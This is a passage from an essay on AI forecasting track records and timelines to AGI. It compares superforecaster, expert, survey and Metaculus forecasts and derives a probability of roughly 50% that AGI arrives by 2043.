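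| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were badly surprised, the superforecasters more so. But four questions are a small sample, and they are closely related because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. Across all resolved questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The institute found no clear link between a person's accuracy and their estimate of existential risk, so we can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecast to trust.

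The pattern has continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who assumed that events they expected in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd also found that his own 2025 figures for the end of 2026 were too low.

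Some people who expected very fast progress overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the scenario's final stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

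Another optimistic forecast, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, will soon be testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at about 6%. If the date passes without powerful AI, that should favor the 6% estimate over a 50% one by a likelihood ratio of almost two. It would be only weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2043.

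Forecasts about the physical world, by contrast, have often been too optimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected 31 predictions, made between 1940 and 2023, of when self-driving cars would arrive. They judged 27 too optimistic, and the other four had not yet come due. The forecasting record therefore supports earlier dates for mathematics, software and other computer work, but gives much less reason to move the date for AGI that must also cook, build and repair.

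Experts have also misjudged the order in which jobs would be automated. In a 2016 survey that the two forecasters cite, AI researchers expected machines to take over AI research later than all human tasks, which is logically impossible because AI research is one of those tasks. Ten years later, AI research is among the kinds of work that AI is changing fastest.

### Newer forecasts of AGI

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. They were also worried about their method, which extrapolated METR's time horizon to the point where AI could replace a company's programmers. Nobody knows which time horizon that is, or whether any would be enough. They preferred a newer method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

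METR's estimate for Anthropic came less than three months later. On November 10, all the project's forecasters predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably exist at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed AI down much. A company with this technology would choose to rely entirely on AI researchers over having a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given a 50% chance of reaching this stage before 2029.

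A shift this large after one report shows that the forecast is sensitive to a few measurements. Kokotajlo (2026) had already reported in April that Eli Lifland's median for an automated coder had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Forecasters who repeatedly revise their dates in one direction have probably been reacting too slowly, though the AI Futures Project had moved its dates later before it moved them earlier.

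AI researchers as a group expect AGI much later. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. Their median date for this "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier. They also gave it a 10% chance by 2027, and a straight line from there to 50% in 2047 gives 42% by January 2043.

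| Milestone | Date of forecast | Forecast | Implied probability by January 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agrees that AGI exists (non-physical work, at up to five times human cost) | 2026 | 25% by the end of 2039 and 50% by the end of 2050, if it happens by 2100 | 25.5% |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people (survey of AI researchers) | Late 2023 | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | 42% |
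| Someone announces the first general AI system (Metaculus) | July 2026 | 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 | 88% |
| A superhuman AI researcher exists (AI Futures Project) | November 2026 | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | No direct figure |

The Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, do well on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a model car from instructions. The system can cost any amount to run, so it could meet the definition years before AI is cheap enough to do most work.

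To turn a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher into a forecast of AGI, a forecaster also needs the probability that AGI would follow. Suppose someone gives a 90% chance that such a researcher will exist by 2033, and a 90% chance that cheap AI for nearly all work, including robots, will follow within ten years. Multiplying the two gives an 81% chance of AGI by 2043. Forecasters would disagree mostly about the second figure. Someone who thinks factories and robots will take decades even with brilliant AI researchers might put it at 40%, which lowers the result to 36%.

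### A new prior

Weighting the three direct figures equally gives an arithmetic mean of 52%, or 55% using the geometric mean of the odds. A prior of about 50%, twice the essay's 24.8%, is therefore a reasonable summary of these forecasts. The range, from 25.5% to 88%, is wider than the 8% to 58% behind the 2023 figure, so anyone who uses 50% should expect well-informed people to disagree strongly.

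The institute's panel used a definition that leaves out physical work, so its forecast for AGI in the full sense should be lower than 25.5%. But the panel answered before METR's November estimate, and experts have expected slower progress than occurred on most AI questions that have resolved. The survey of researchers is older still, and its milestone is stricter than AGI because it requires machines to beat people at everything. No formula settles how to weigh these differences, but a forecaster who uses the strictest definition of AGI might start at 35% or 40%, and one who cares only about computer work might start at 65% or more.

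Delays also matter less when AGI is expected sooner. If the institute's panel moved all its dates five years earlier, its forecast for January 2043 would rise from 25.5% to about 35%. A three-year delay would still lower that forecast by around five and a half points, but the proportional loss would fall from 21% to 16%. For a forecaster who gives a 78% chance by January 2040 and 81% by January 2043, the same delay would lower the 2043 forecast by three points, or 4%.

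A long delay that starts soon, however, would have a large effect. A ten-year halt beginning in early 2027 would lower the Metaculus forecasters' probability of AGI by 2043 from 88% to about 61%, the chance they now give to AGI by January 2033. As forecasters expect AGI sooner, ordinary recessions and trade disputes lose most of their effect on the 2043 probability. The remaining effect comes mainly from events in the next few years that could stop development for a decade or more.
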